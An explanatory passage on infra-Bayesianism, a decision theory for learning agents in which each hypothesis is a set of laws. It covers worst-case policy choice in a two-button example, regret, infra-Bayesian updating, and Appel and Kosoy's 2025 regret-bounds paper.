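Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, in which each hypothesis is a set of laws instead of a single law and describes only part of how the environment behaves. The agent values a policy by its lowest expected reward under any law in the set. Wyeth and Hutter apply the same kind of worst-case rule to AIXI's missing probability, but the sets in infra-Bayesianism can represent any kind of partial knowledge.

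In the two-button example, suppose the agent's hypothesis is that exactly one button pays 1 in each round, and that whoever chooses that button can't see the agent's coin toss. This hypothesis is a set of laws that covers every way of choosing the paying button, including uncomputable ways and always choosing the button the agent is less likely to press. Pressing a predictable button has a worst-case value of 0, while tossing a fair coin has a value of 1/2 under every law in the set, so the agent tosses a coin. Because it doesn't need to predict which button will pay, the environment can be far more complex than any of its hypotheses.

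The agent can also learn which of several sets is right. Suppose a second hypothesis is that the left button pays with probability at least 0.7 in every round, whatever has happened before. The agent should learn to earn nearly 0.7 per round if this is true, and nearly 0.5 if only the first hypothesis is true. It can try the left button and return to tossing a coin if that button pays too rarely. Regret here means the shortfall from the reward that the true hypothesis guarantees, which over 10,000 rounds is 7,000 if the second hypothesis is true and 5,000 if only the first is.

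If an agent updates such beliefs only by applying Bayes' rule to each law in a set, the worst law after an observation may differ from the worst law for its original plan. This could lead the agent to abandon a plan it had good reason to make. Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this by also tracking the reward the agent would have expected if other observations had occurred.

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy prove regret bounds for a general setting in which each decision allows a set of probability distributions over outcomes, and an opponent picks from the set in every round, possibly in response to the whole history. Their upper and lower bounds differ, but they are close enough to determine which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn with regret that grows as T raised to a power below one, where T is the number of rounds. They apply the theory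 to a form of bandit problem and to reinforcement learning with finitely many states. They do not address how much computation the learner would need.

This approach still requires one of the sets to contain the true law, but this is much easier to satisfy than requiring the exact law to be in the class. The agent is also guaranteed only the reward that the hypothesis ensures. If the left button gave a reward every time, but the agent's only hypothesis were that exactly one button gives a reward in each round, the agent could keep choosing by coin toss and earn, on average, half of the available reward. Adding more precise hypotheses reduces such losses but gives the agent more to learn. Irreversible choices also remain a problem, because the agent may have to act before it can learn which set contains the true law.
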